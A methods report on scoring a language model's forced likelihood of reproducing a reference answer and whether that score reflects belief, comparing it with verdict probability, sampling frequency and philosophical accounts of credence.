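# Forcing a language model to reproduce a reference answer: what the resulting likelihood says about its beliefs

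## What the probe does and why people use it

A large language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and it writes by picking one continuation after another. It can also compute the probability of each piece of a passage that somebody else has written. Forced reproduction of a reference answer uses this ability. The investigator shows the model a question and a solution that the dataset treats as correct (the *reference solution*, or *reference answer* where only the final result matters), tells the model to verify or rewrite the solution, and measures the probability the model gives to that same solution as its reply. Investigators hope that a high probability means the model believes the solution.

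This report's working definition is that a model believes an answer if it would produce that answer, and rely on it in later steps, without anyone supplying it. Philosophers have stricter accounts of when a probability counts as a belief, but the measurement is the same under any of them.

Investigators usually use such a probe when a model answers a question wrongly and they want to know why. The model may lack the answer, it may hold a competing answer that it produces instead, or it may have the right answer stored but almost never write it. These problems need different fixes, such as new training data or a better way of eliciting answers, but investigators can't tell which problem they have from the wrong answer alone.

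*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to take the last possibility seriously. The researchers asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the candidates by hand. They had also trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, this classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 samples.

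Further training can produce a similar gap. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The resulting models gave answers about as wrong as their training data in free writing, but still put more probability on the true option in multiple-choice questions. A classifier on the activations separated the trained kind of wrong answer from the truth less well as the training answers got worse. An investigator's conclusion can therefore depend on which measurement they use.

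### How a fixed text gets a score

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. After "The capital of Australia is", an imaginary model might put 0.6 on "Canberra", 0.3 on "Sydney" and divide the remaining 0.1 among all other tokens. When the model writes on its own, a program picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. *Greedy decoding* always picks the most probable token. *Sampling* picks at random according to the probabilities, so this model would write "Sydney" about three times in ten.

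In *teacher forcing*, the investigator supplies the whole text and reads the probability the model gives each token, even where the model would have picked a different one. If the next token in the text is "Sydney" and the model gives it a probability of 0.3, the score there is 0.3, and the model predicts the following token as if it had written "Sydney" itself. The name comes from training, where, as *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) explains, the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it and never from its own earlier guesses. A transformer, the usual design of language model, processes all positions of a supplied text at once, so a single run of the network (a *forward pass*) yields every probability. The probability of the supplied text under teacher forcing is its *forced likelihood*.

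That likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, and it shrinks fast as the text gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used teacher forcing to find passages that models had memorised. They give the example of fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, which have a combined likelihood of about 0.5%. For a hundred such tokens, it is about 0.0027%. With the same prompt and sampling settings, a text with a likelihood of 0.5% should appear word for word in about one reply in two hundred. In practice, programs add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying, because the products become too small to store accurately. A *log-probability* is 0 for a token with probability 1 and falls as the token becomes less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.9 is about −0.1, and that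 of 0.001 is about −6.9.

A long solution thus tends to score below a short one merely for being long. The common remedy is to average over the tokens. Write $p_i$ for the probability of the $i$-th token of a solution $a$, given the prompt $x$ and the solution's earlier tokens. For a solution of $n$ tokens,

$$P_{\text{norm}}(a \mid x) = \sqrt[n]{p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_n} = \exp\left(\frac{\log p_1 + \log p_2 + \dots + \log p_n}{n}\right).$$

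This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, or *length-normalised likelihood*. For four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.95, the product is 0.342 and its fourth root is 0.76. Much of the measure's appeal is that it shows how strongly the model favours the reference answer, while accuracy records only whether the final answer was right. *LUMOS* (2026), a study that traces facts from training data to model answers, uses both measures for this reason.

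*When Calibration Depends on the Scoring Rule* (2026) points out that, for a fixed list of candidate answers, the summed log-probabilities, once rescaled, are the model's own distribution over that list, while the per-token averages are a popular heuristic without that meaning. EleutherAI's *multiple choice normalization* adds that the average depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which is why the group's evaluation software divides the sum by the number of bytes instead.

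Averaging causes a worse problem with full worked solutions, because it can hide the tokens that matter. In *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a small model to score reasoning written by larger ones. The first token of each step was regularly improbable, since the reasoning could have gone in another direction there, and the tokens after it were easy to predict. An eight-token step that opened with "But again" had an average log-probability of −2.15 per token, while a 67-token step with the same opening averaged −0.41. These correspond to probabilities of roughly 0.12 and 0.66, and most of the difference arises because the longer step has more easy tokens to offset the improbable opening. A disputed digit can be hidden in the same way. If forty-nine tokens of a solution get 0.99 and the digit gets 0.001, the length-normalised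 likelihood is still 0.86, so anyone looking for disagreement needs the probability of each token as well as the average.

### The procedure

No published study seems to run the verify-or-rewrite probe in exactly the form described below, but its parts are standard. The evidence about it comes from studies whose designs share most of those parts.

1. Choose a question and a reference solution.
2. Write a prompt that contains both, with an instruction to verify or rewrite the solution. An invented example:

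> Question: Pens come in packs of 12. Rosa buys 7 packs and gives away 15 pens. How many pens does she have left?
>
> Solution: 7 × 12 = 84. 84 − 15 = 69. She has 69 pens left.
>
> Check this solution. If it is correct, write it out again in full.

3. Append the solution a second time, at the place where the model's reply would begin, as if the model had written it.
4. Run one forward pass over the prompt and the appended text.
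5. Read the probability of each token in the second copy, average the logarithms, and convert the average back into a probability. The result is the *rewrite likelihood*.

The model is shown the reference because, given only the question, it may assign a correct solution a low score if it would have worded the solution differently. Showing the reference gives the model the wording, so if a token still gets a low probability, disagreement becomes a natural explanation. Suppose the prompt contained a *corrupted reference*, a copy with the planted error "84 − 15 = 79". A model inclined to correct mistakes would shift probability from 79 to 69 at that point in its reply.

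Small choices in step 3 can spoil the measurement. A natural reply to "Check this solution" begins "Yes, this is correct", so the opening token of the reference scores low for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure in a related task. They quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model to forecast, from five permitted numbers, how many readers would answer it correctly. On 118 of 120 items, Qwen3-4B's most probable next token was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question. The five numbers had a median total probability near 10⁻¹⁵, yet rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 still produced a tidy-looking forecast. The researchers recommend checking the total probability of the permitted replies and starting the reply with a few fixed words that lead into the answer.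 In the pens example, those words could be "Here is the solution again:".

It is also hard to say what counts as a high likelihood. *InfoSFT* (2026) reports that several Qwen and Llama models gave their own correct responses to mathematics and programming questions an average token probability between 0.90 and 0.95. This is an arithmetic mean, which is never below the geometric mean. But a model can predict most of a text's tokens correctly without being able to produce the text itself. In *What Does a Token Cost?*, Du, Han and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions written by a 72-billion-parameter model and teacher-forced smaller models on them, without showing them the solutions beforehand. The top guess of a model with half a billion parameters was the right token 92–95% of the time. When the same model wrote whole solutions alone, its accuracy was 54 points below the large model's,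 and it still trailed by 38 points when given the first half of a solution. Under teacher forcing, the correct text replaces every wrong guess before the next prediction, so mistakes never accumulate.

### Three other measurements on the same question

The measure closest to the rewrite likelihood is the *question-only likelihood*. The investigator removes the reference from the prompt, keeps the question, and scores the same solution text. Before length normalisation, this likelihood is the expected share of sampled replies that match the reference word for word, which is a demanding standard for a solution several sentences long. When a question calls for reasoning, *LUMOS* places the model's own *reasoning trace* (the text it writes before its final answer) between the question and the answer, then scores the answer.

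The *verdict probability* comes from asking the model to judge an answer instead of reproducing it. The prompt gives the question and an answer and asks whether the answer is correct. The investigator then reads the probability of "True" or "Yes" as the next token. Researchers often write this as P(True), and Gekhman and colleagues trace it to a 2022 paper by Kadavath and colleagues. Because only one token is scored, the solution's wording no longer enters the score directly, but the token's position matters more. Guo and colleagues found that the default P(True) measure in lm-polygraph, a software library for confidence scores, read the probability of "True" at a point where Qwen3 models were about to write an answer letter or an option label. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, the scores separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. Comparing "True" with "False" at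 the same position raised the separation to 0.66, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An investigator can measure *answer frequency* without token probabilities by sampling many responses to the bare question and counting the share that end in a given answer. *Self-consistency*, a method introduced by Xuezhi Wang and colleagues, takes the most frequent final answer as the model's answer, and its frequency can serve as a measure of confidence. *RoiRL* (2025) describes a typical routine, which samples a set number of solutions, extracts each final answer from a marked box, uses algebra software to merge equivalent forms such as 0.5 and ½, counts the answers, and breaks ties at random. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) instead breaks ties in favour of the answer whose supporting responses are shorter on average, and it leaves unreadable responses out of the vote. For the pens question,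 every response that ends in "69" counts towards that answer, regardless of its reasoning or wording, while the question-only likelihood covers only one wording.

| Measurement | What the prompt contains | What it scores | Cost per question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite likelihood | Question, reference solution, instruction to verify or rewrite | Every token of the reference solution | One forward pass | Probabilities of tokens the investigator supplies |
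| Question-only likelihood | Question | Every token of the reference solution | One forward pass | Probabilities of tokens the investigator supplies |
| Verdict probability | Question, supplied answer, request for a verdict | One token, "True" or "Yes" | One forward pass | Probabilities of the next token |
| Answer frequency | Question | No tokens; counts final answers | Many full responses | Text output only |

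Much of the interest in forced scoring comes from how little computation it takes compared with generating responses. *PRISM* (2026) timed both on the same graphics card, using 256 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Scoring the reference answers took 8.9 seconds, and generating one response to each problem took 556.7 seconds. Sampling several responses per problem multiplies the generation time by the number of responses. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) sampled sixteen new solutions per competition problem from an eight-billion-parameter model. Each solution took about 5,400 tokens, for a total of about 86,000 per problem. Computing the verdict probability and the average log-probability of a stored solution required no generated tokens.

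Generating a fresh solution costs more, but in the same study it separated correct answers from wrong ones better than either likelihood score. The fresh solution agreed with 80% of the correct answers under test and 9% of the wrong ones. The verdict probability, at its best cut-off, accepted 73% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones, and the average log-probability accepted 62% and 30%. The figures for wrong answers are rough because there were only 99 of them, all from variants of one model.

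Limited access to token probabilities can rule out the probe regardless of its cost. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) note in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that a commercial model accessed over the internet may return no token probabilities at all. Some services return them for text the model has generated but not for text the user supplies, so a researcher can measure the probability of a verdict the model generates but not of a solution it is forced to reproduce.

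### The central worry

The prompt itself may produce the high score. Before scoring starts, the investigator shows the model the solution and tells it to write it out. A model that can copy text and follow instructions will then give the solution a high probability, whatever it would have answered on its own. *Beyond Representational Similarity* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of visible text without any instruction to copy it. To detect plagiarism, the study scored the same document with and without a suspected source in the prompt. In 300 pairs of documents, the relevant parts of the source were replaced, in steps, with unrelated news passages. Reused passages gained more probability when more of the real source remained, while newly written passages gained almost nothing. This was true of all three models tested. In the rewrite probe, the scored text repeats the source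 token for token, so the gain should be larger still. A model that would have answered 79 to the pens question, or that had no idea, could give a probability near 1 to a "69" it has just read and been told to repeat. A high rewrite likelihood therefore fits all three explanations of the original failure: the model may lack the answer, prefer another one, or have it and rarely write it.

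## What the score measures, in symbols and numbers

Write $x$ for the question, $r$ for the reference solution and $I$ for the instruction to verify or rewrite it. In these symbols, the rewrite likelihood is

$$p(r \mid x, r, I),$$

where the bar reads "given". Whether the model prefers the solution on its own is a matter of the question-only likelihood, $p(r \mid x)$. The $r$ to the right of the bar stands for text in the prompt. It does not mean that the model has already replied with $r$, which would make the probability 1 by definition. A model can read a solution and reply with something else, so the score could in principle be any number between 0 and 1.

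Nothing about the first probability fixes the second. Suppose the question, solution, instruction and reply form one long text. By the chain rule of probability, everything after the question has the joint probability

$$p(r, I, r \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(I \mid x, r)\; p(r \mid x, r, I).$$

The first factor is the model's own preference for the solution, and the last is the probe's score. Each factor can take any value between 0 and 1, whatever the others are.

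The blog post *What does a language model model?* explains that the network gives a distribution over the next token for any context, and that only the procedure of appending tokens one by one turns these distributions into a probability for a whole sequence. The two probabilities above come from different contexts at every token. The same trained weights compute both, so they may well rise and fall together in practice, but only experiments can establish that.

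### A toy model of copying and preference

A toy model, which is an illustration and doesn't describe any real network, gives a feel for how much of the preference could survive. At each token, the model copies the reference with probability $c$. Otherwise it draws a token from its own preference, which gives the reference token a probability $q$. The reference token's total probability is then

$$s = c + (1 - c)\,q.$$

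Let $c$ be 0.95. A token the model would favour anyway, with $q = 0.6$, scores 0.98, and one it would rarely write, with $q = 0.1$, scores 0.955. The natural logarithms of 0.6 and 0.1 differ by 1.79, while those of the scores differ by about 0.026, so copying shrinks the gap roughly seventyfold.

| Copying probability $c$ | Score when $q = 0.6$ | Score when $q = 0.1$ | Difference in log-probability |
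|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 1.79 |
| 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.550 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 0.960 | 0.910 | 0.053 |
| 0.95 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.026 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.991 | 0.005 |

An investigator who knew $c$ exactly could undo this by computing $q = (s - c)/(1 - c)$. But $q$ is very sensitive to $c$. A score of 0.98 implies a $q$ of 0.8 if $c$ is 0.90, 0.6 if $c$ is 0.95, and 0 if $c$ is 0.98. The score alone is therefore compatible with either a strong preference for the reference or none.

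The effect on a whole solution's likelihood depends on how many tokens are in dispute. If $q = 0.6$ for all fifty tokens of a solution, the likelihood is $0.98^{50}$, or about 0.36. If $q = 0.1$ for all of them, it is about 0.10, and the difference is easy to see. But if $q = 0.1$ for only one token, such as a disputed digit might be, and 0.6 for the rest, the likelihood falls only from 0.364 to 0.355, and the length-normalised likelihood from 0.98 to 0.9795.

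The toy model assumes that $c$ is constant and that reading the solution leaves $q$ unchanged. In a real network $c$ probably varies from token to token, so an estimate made at one place in the text may be wrong at another. Reading the solution may also change $q$. A model that would have answered 79 might favour 69 after processing the subtraction in the prompt, even without any copying. A perfect correction for copying would then recover the model's preference after reading the answer, but this report's working definition requires a belief to be detectable without supplying the answer.

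### Controls that follow from the toy model

Because $c$ is unknown, a single score is hard to interpret, but comparing scores can help. Suppose the model's own preference at the disputed point in the pens solution is 0.9 for 69 and 0.05 for 79, and that $c$ is 0.95 with the instruction to rewrite and 0.70 without it. These numbers are invented, and the formula gives the scores.

| Prompt | $c$ | Token scored | Score |
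|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reference and instruction | 0.95 | 69 | 0.995 |
| Corrupted reference and instruction | 0.95 | 79 | 0.953 |
| Unrelated reference and instruction | 0.95 | A token the model would not write itself | 0.950 |
| Correct reference, no instruction | 0.70 | 69 | 0.970 |
| Corrupted reference, no instruction | 0.70 | 79 | 0.715 |
| Question only | 0 | 69 | 0.900 |

**A corrupted reference.** If the model copies the original and corrupted references equally readily, subtracting one score from the other removes $c$ as a separate term and leaves $(1-c)$ times the difference in preference. Here that is 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.04. The investigator can also look at the tokens that the prompt did not contain. When the prompt contains 79, the toy model gives 69 a probability of 0.045, about 95% of the probability not assigned to 79. That share equals 0.9/0.95, the model's own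 preference for 69 among the alternatives to 79, so it doesn't depend on $c$. In a real network these leftover probabilities may be too small to trust.

The corrupted line "84 − 15 = 79" contains an obvious arithmetic error. A model that can subtract will assign 79 a low probability even if, given only the question, it would have set up the problem wrongly and never reached that line. A difference between the two scores can therefore reflect the model's ability to check arithmetic rather than its ability to solve the problem. To separate these abilities, an investigator could corrupt an early step and carry the error consistently through the rest of the solution.

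**An unrelated reference.** The investigator keeps the question but asks the model to rewrite an unrelated text, such as the solution to a different problem. The model would be unlikely to produce that text in answer to the question, so the text's less predictable tokens score close to $c$. If the correct reference scores no higher than such texts, the probe has detected only copying.

The closest published test of this idea concerns memorisation. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, asked the instruction-tuned model OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 comparable passages from outside it. The model reproduced both kinds at essentially the same rate. Testing only the training passages could have led someone to take the high success rate as evidence of memorisation. Similarly, an investigator who runs the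 rewrite probe only on correct references could take a high likelihood as evidence of belief.

The same study turns the comparison into a statistical test. The investigator scores $N$ control texts and one candidate, counts the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, adds 1, and divides by $N + 1$. If 2 of 99 controls match or beat the candidate, the p-value is 0.03. It takes at least 19 controls to reach 0.05. Anything that raises all scores equally, such as copying or obedience to instructions, leaves the ranking unchanged, so the investigator doesn't need to know $c$. The test is valid only if the controls resemble the candidate in source, format and length. Failing the test isn't evidence against memorisation, since the method may be unable to bring it out. Both limits would also apply to a test of preference.

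**The same text without the instruction.** Here the prompt contains the question and the solution but no request to verify or rewrite. Together with the question-only likelihood, this splits the rise in score into two parts:

$$\log \frac{p(r \mid x, r, I)}{p(r \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(r \mid x, r, I)}{p(r \mid x, r)} + \log \frac{p(r \mid x, r)}{p(r \mid x)}.$$

The first term on the right measures the effect of the instruction, and the second measures the effect of making the solution visible. In the invented example, dropping the instruction also makes the probe more sensitive by widening the gap between the correct and corrupted references from about 0.04 to about 0.26. But without an instruction, little in the prompt leads the model to begin repeating a text, so the opening tokens may score low whatever the model believes about the answer.

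### Length

Likelihood shrinks with length, so a small value does not mean that the model rejects the text. In their study of memorised books, Cooper and colleagues slid a 100-token window along each book, put the first 50 tokens in the prompt, and multiplied the probabilities of the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if the product was at least 0.1%, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 87.1% per token. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages that met a stricter threshold of 25% still covered more than half of George Orwell's *1984*.

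The control was a novel published after the model's training. In the runs with 200 or more tokens of preceding text, excluding the copyright notice and famous quotations, only one passage in about 62,000 reached a likelihood of 10⁻¹⁶, and none reached 10⁻¹⁵. Ordinary unseen prose therefore had a geometric mean probability of at most about 0.5 per token, compared with the threshold of 0.87. Length normalisation makes this difference look moderate, although it corresponds to a factor of 10¹³ in the likelihood.

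These thresholds don't carry over to the rewrite probe, because in the book study the prompt contained only the text before the passage.

Short texts have a different weakness, because a model can often guess them. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia. Given fifty tokens of an article, the base version of OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens exactly in 7.54% of articles from its training period. The rate was 1.84% for articles written later, so guessing could account for about a quarter of the matches. For fifty-token continuations, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A final answer such as "69 pens" is only a few tokens long, and few continuations are plausible once the working has reached "84 − 15 =".

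### Wording

A language model divides an answer's probability among the different ways of wording it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to the pens question, 69, with a total probability of 0.7 spread evenly over ten wordings, and answers 79 with a probability of 0.15, always in the same wording. Each wording of 69 then has a probability of 0.07, so an investigator who scores one wording of each answer will wrongly conclude that the model is more likely to answer 79.

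Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option, "Whirlpool bath", loses probability to "Bathtub", which a model is more likely to write even though it isn't on the list. GPT-3 correctly chose "USA" over "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but switched to "Canada" when the researchers reworded the right answer as "U.S. of A.".

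Their remedy divides the probability of an answer after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". The ratio favours answers that the question makes more likely, even if their wording is rare. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, the remedy raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the model chooses a continuation for a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%.

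A gain in accuracy doesn't prove that competition between wordings caused the original errors. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) looked for a more direct test in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. They added up the probabilities of all the listed answers. The remaining probability is the most that unlisted wordings could have received. If it is smaller than the top answer's lead over the runner-up, competition can't have changed the model's choice. In their example, "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, which leaves 0.10. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath".

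The test covered six models and three multiple-choice datasets. When the prompt contained only the question, with or without worked examples, no model passed the test on more than 20% of the questions in any dataset. When the prompt also listed the answers with letters and included two worked examples, the three instruction-tuned models passed on more than 95%. In this second setup, the models replied with a single letter, which leaves little room for different wordings.

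Listing the answer choices in the prompt can remove nearly all the competition from other strings, but it did not reliably make the models more accurate. With one worked example on MMLU, OPT 30B put 2.5% of its probability on the answer choices when the question appeared without them, and it chose correctly 33.9% of the time. Adding the choices as lettered options raised that probability to 97.9% but lowered accuracy to 27.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. By contrast, the FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003 models did well only when the prompt included the options.

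Another comparison in the same study is closer to the rewrite probe. On MMLU, averaged over the models and with no worked examples, showing the options without the question raised their total probability from 0% to 67%. Adding the question raised it by only about 3 more percentage points, although it improved accuracy by about 12. The models got the wording from the options and relied mostly on the question to tell right answers from wrong ones. A visible text can therefore get a high probability with little contribution from the question, as the toy model predicts when $c$ is large.

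More recent work suggests that wording still affects likelihood scores in larger models. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish translation of it, so both had access to the same facts. On a set of school science questions, the smallest English model beat its Spanish counterpart by 5.3 points when scored by raw likelihood. The gap vanished when the models wrote their answers freely, with both scoring close to 33%. Dividing by the number of tokens to normalise for length did not correct for the mismatch in wording, and widened the gap in likelihood scoring to 8.0 points.

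The researchers then replaced only the correct answer with the paraphrase to which the model assigned the highest probability. Measured accuracy rose by about 8% in the smallest English model and 14% in the two larger ones, which they took as a sign that the models had already learned the answers. But choosing the most probable of several paraphrases raises the score of any answer, right or wrong, and when the researchers did this for the wrong options instead, accuracy fell by a similar amount. Their proposed method avoids the problem by using the most probable paraphrase of every option, and it shrinks the gaps between models trained on the same facts.

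It also isn't always clear which wordings to group together. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that paraphrases rarely mean exactly the same thing and carry different amounts of information, so there is no theoretical reason for a model to give them equal probabilities. The answers "69" and "69, since 84 − 15 = 69" give the same number, but the second also makes a claim about how to calculate it.

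In addition, no text in the group may be the opening of another. The forced likelihood of "69" includes every reply that begins that way, such as "69 pens", unless the investigator also scores the token that ends the reply. Without that token, adding the likelihoods of "69" and "69 pens" counts some replies twice, and the total can exceed 1.

Showing the model the reference removes the competition between wordings, but at the cost of introducing $c$.

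### The link with sampling

Sampling avoids the choice of wording by looking only at the final answer. Write $a$ for a final answer and $z$ for the reasoning trace before it. A model can reach the same answer by many traces, so its total probability of giving that answer is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, z).$$

This is the average of $p(a \mid x, z)$ over traces, with each trace weighted by its probability under the model. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) uses the identity to explain that self-consistency works because repeated sampling estimates which answers many plausible traces support. The frequency of $a$ among the sampled answers is one estimate of this average. An investigator can also estimate it by sampling only the traces, appending $a$ to each, and averaging the forced likelihoods of $a$. *Reinforcing General Reasoning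 without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses these forced likelihoods to train models.

A model might produce four traces for the pens question. One works through the problem correctly, and the answer 69 has a probability of 0.9 after it. The other three make mistakes, and 69 has probabilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after them. The mean is 0.275, so if these traces are representative, about 27.5% of sampled responses should end in 69. Averaging the logarithms and exponentiating the result gives 0.12, which does not estimate that frequency. Length normalisation averages logarithms over the tokens within one text, which makes it easy to average them over traces by mistake.

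Reading off the answer's probability is less noisy than sampling a final answer, but the gain may be modest. If the four traces were equally common and the investigator drew a hundred at random, the typical error would be about 0.045 when counting sampled answers and 0.036 when averaging probabilities. Most of the noise comes from which traces are drawn, and forcing the answer doesn't reduce that part.

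A full worked solution contains its own reasoning, so scoring it from the question alone gives $p(z \mid x)\,p(a \mid x, z)$ for that one trace, which is a single term of the sum. That term may be tiny even if the model nearly always reaches the right answer by other routes or in other words. Scoring only the tokens of the final answer measures whether the model can finish a correct solution that someone else has started. In the example, those tokens can score 0.9 because the reference reasoning leads up to them, while the model's overall chance of giving that answer is 0.275.

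### Answers that sampling misses

Counting answers fails when the answer is rare. If an answer has probability $p$, the chance that $n$ independent samples all miss it is

$$(1 - p)^n.$$

If an answer has probability $p = 0.001$, it will appear once on average in $n = 1{,}000$ samples, but the chance that it never appears is $(1-p)^n \approx 0.37$. It takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conversely, if the correct answer doesn't appear in a thousand samples, its probability is unlikely to be above 0.3%. So for the questions in Gekhman and colleagues' study where all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong, the correct answer was probably rare, but its probability was not necessarily zero.

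Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024) checked the formula against real samples in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*. For 250 Wikipedia passages, they computed the forced likelihood of each continuation with the model Pythia 6.9B and sampled 1,000 continuations per passage. The predicted chances of seeing the exact continuation matched the observed ones. The paper also gives an example of how greedy decoding can mislead. In one passage, a larger Pythia model ranked the correct token second at a single point, so greedy decoding diverged from the text there and never returned to it. Yet the full passage had a 16.2% chance of appearing in any one sample, so about six samples should be enough to see it.

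Forced scoring can measure probabilities far too small to detect by sampling. For Llama 3.1 70B, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues set thresholds for memorisation by scoring recent books by the writers whose work they were testing. The thresholds ranged from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ for a fifty-token passage. A passage with a likelihood of 10⁻²¹ would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to appear with 95% certainty, which at a thousand attempts per second would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers still treat passages above the threshold as memorised, but they no longer call them extractable unless someone could produce them in a realistic number of attempts. A similar distinction is useful for beliefs, because a correct answer can score well above comparable wrong ones even if the model will never give it in practice.

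### When the two methods should agree

Forced likelihood and answer frequency estimate the same number only if several conditions hold.

- **The answer strings must match.** If the investigator scores only "8/5" but counts responses ending in "1.6" as correct too, the answer frequency will be higher. Counting exact strings instead would split the votes between the two forms, which is a particular problem for proofs and computer programs.
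- **The temperature must match.** Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution before sampling. At a temperature of 1 the model samples from its unaltered probabilities. With two possible answers at 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 0.94 and 0.06, so the second answer appears less than a third as often as its unaltered likelihood suggests.
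- **Nothing may be cut off.** Top-$k$ sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens at each step and rescales them. A token in forty-first place has a positive probability under teacher forcing but never appears when $k$ is 40. Cooper and colleagues' book study handles this by applying the same cut-off to the forced probabilities. A limit on response length causes a similar mismatch, because it removes the longest traces from the count.

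The prompt must match as well. The frequency of an answer among samples drawn after the bare question estimates $p(a \mid x)$, not the rewrite likelihood. To estimate the rewrite likelihood by sampling, an investigator would have to draw replies to the prompt that already contains the solution, most of which would be copies of that solution.

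## Philosophical arguments about when a probability counts as a belief

Every number discussed so far is the probability of a piece of text. A belief is an attitude to a claim, and many different texts can express the same claim. Some research treats text probability and belief as interchangeable. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025), for instance, takes a higher token probability to indicate a stronger belief that the token is correct. Inferring belief from probability needs an argument, and the obvious arguments have problems.

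### From the probability of "Yes" to a degree of belief

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, argue that when researchers write that a model is 95% confident of something, they generally mean literally that the model has a *credence*, a degree of confidence in a claim. The phrase can't be shorthand for the probability of a token, since researchers also use it about claims that have nothing to do with tokens. Nor is it just a label for a useful number, because researchers often want to train models to report their own confidence honestly, which assumes the models have confidence to report.

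Anyone who reads credences off token probabilities therefore needs a *bridge principle*, a rule that connects the two. Keeling and Street consider three, using the question "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?". Suppose a model gives the first token of its reply these invented probabilities:

| First token of the reply | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.50 |
| "yes", "Sure", "Absolutely" | 0.10 |
| "No" and its equivalents | 0.20 |
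| "Probably", "Unsure" | 0.15 |
| Anything else, such as "triangle" | 0.05 |

The *simple* principle equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes", which is 0.50. But "Sure" and "Absolutely" affirm the claim just as well, so leaving them out is arbitrary. Here again, probability is split among equivalent wordings, this time single tokens.

The *additive* principle adds up the probabilities of all the affirmative tokens, which gives a credence of 0.60 in the claim. Doing the same for the negative tokens gives a credence of 0.20 in its denial. The two credences should add up to 1, but they add up to 0.80 because the model also gives some probability to replies that neither affirm nor deny the claim.

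The *normalised* principle divides the affirmative total by the affirmative and negative totals together:

$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.20} = 0.75.$$

The reason for ignoring "triangle" is that it expresses no attitude to the claim, but the division also leaves out "Probably" and "Unsure", which do express one.

Putting hedging words such as "Probably" back into the calculation creates a new difficulty, because each word has both a probability of being produced and a degree of confidence that it expresses. Suppose all of the 0.15 belongs to "Probably". If "Probably" counts as a plain yes, the credence is 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. If it counts as 70% of a yes, the credence is about 0.74. Keeling and Street see no obvious way to choose a rule for combining the two numbers.

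They also object to any principle of this kind. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" means the same as the original question, yet a model may give "Yes" a different probability after it. Picking one phrasing is arbitrary, and averaging over several would need its own justification.

A bridge principle for the rewrite likelihood would have to equate a model's credence in a solution with its probability of repeating that solution on request. This is less plausible than any of the three principles above, because much of that probability may come from copying.

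### Whether experiments can establish credences

Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive. The best argument they see is that credences would explain some of what models can do, such as navigating a simulated place through text commands, but statistical patterns in language might explain the same ability. Activation probes can predict whether a statement is true better than chance, but that only shows the activations carry information about truth. A model whose desires happened to correlate with the truth would give the same result.

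Keeling and Street also doubt the measurements. When a model states its confidence in words, the figure it gives is sampled from several it could have given. How often a model gives an answer depends on the sampling settings, and even when an investigator samples from the model's unaltered probabilities, there is no account of why the resulting frequencies should track a credence. They conclude that models might have credences, but that researchers' statements about those credences are generally false.

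This verdict assumes that a credence is an internal state that helps cause behaviour. Many economists instead use the word for a number that summarises an agent's choices. Keeling and Street argue that existing research does not use the word in this second sense, because researchers who meant it that way would have offered consistent choices as evidence.

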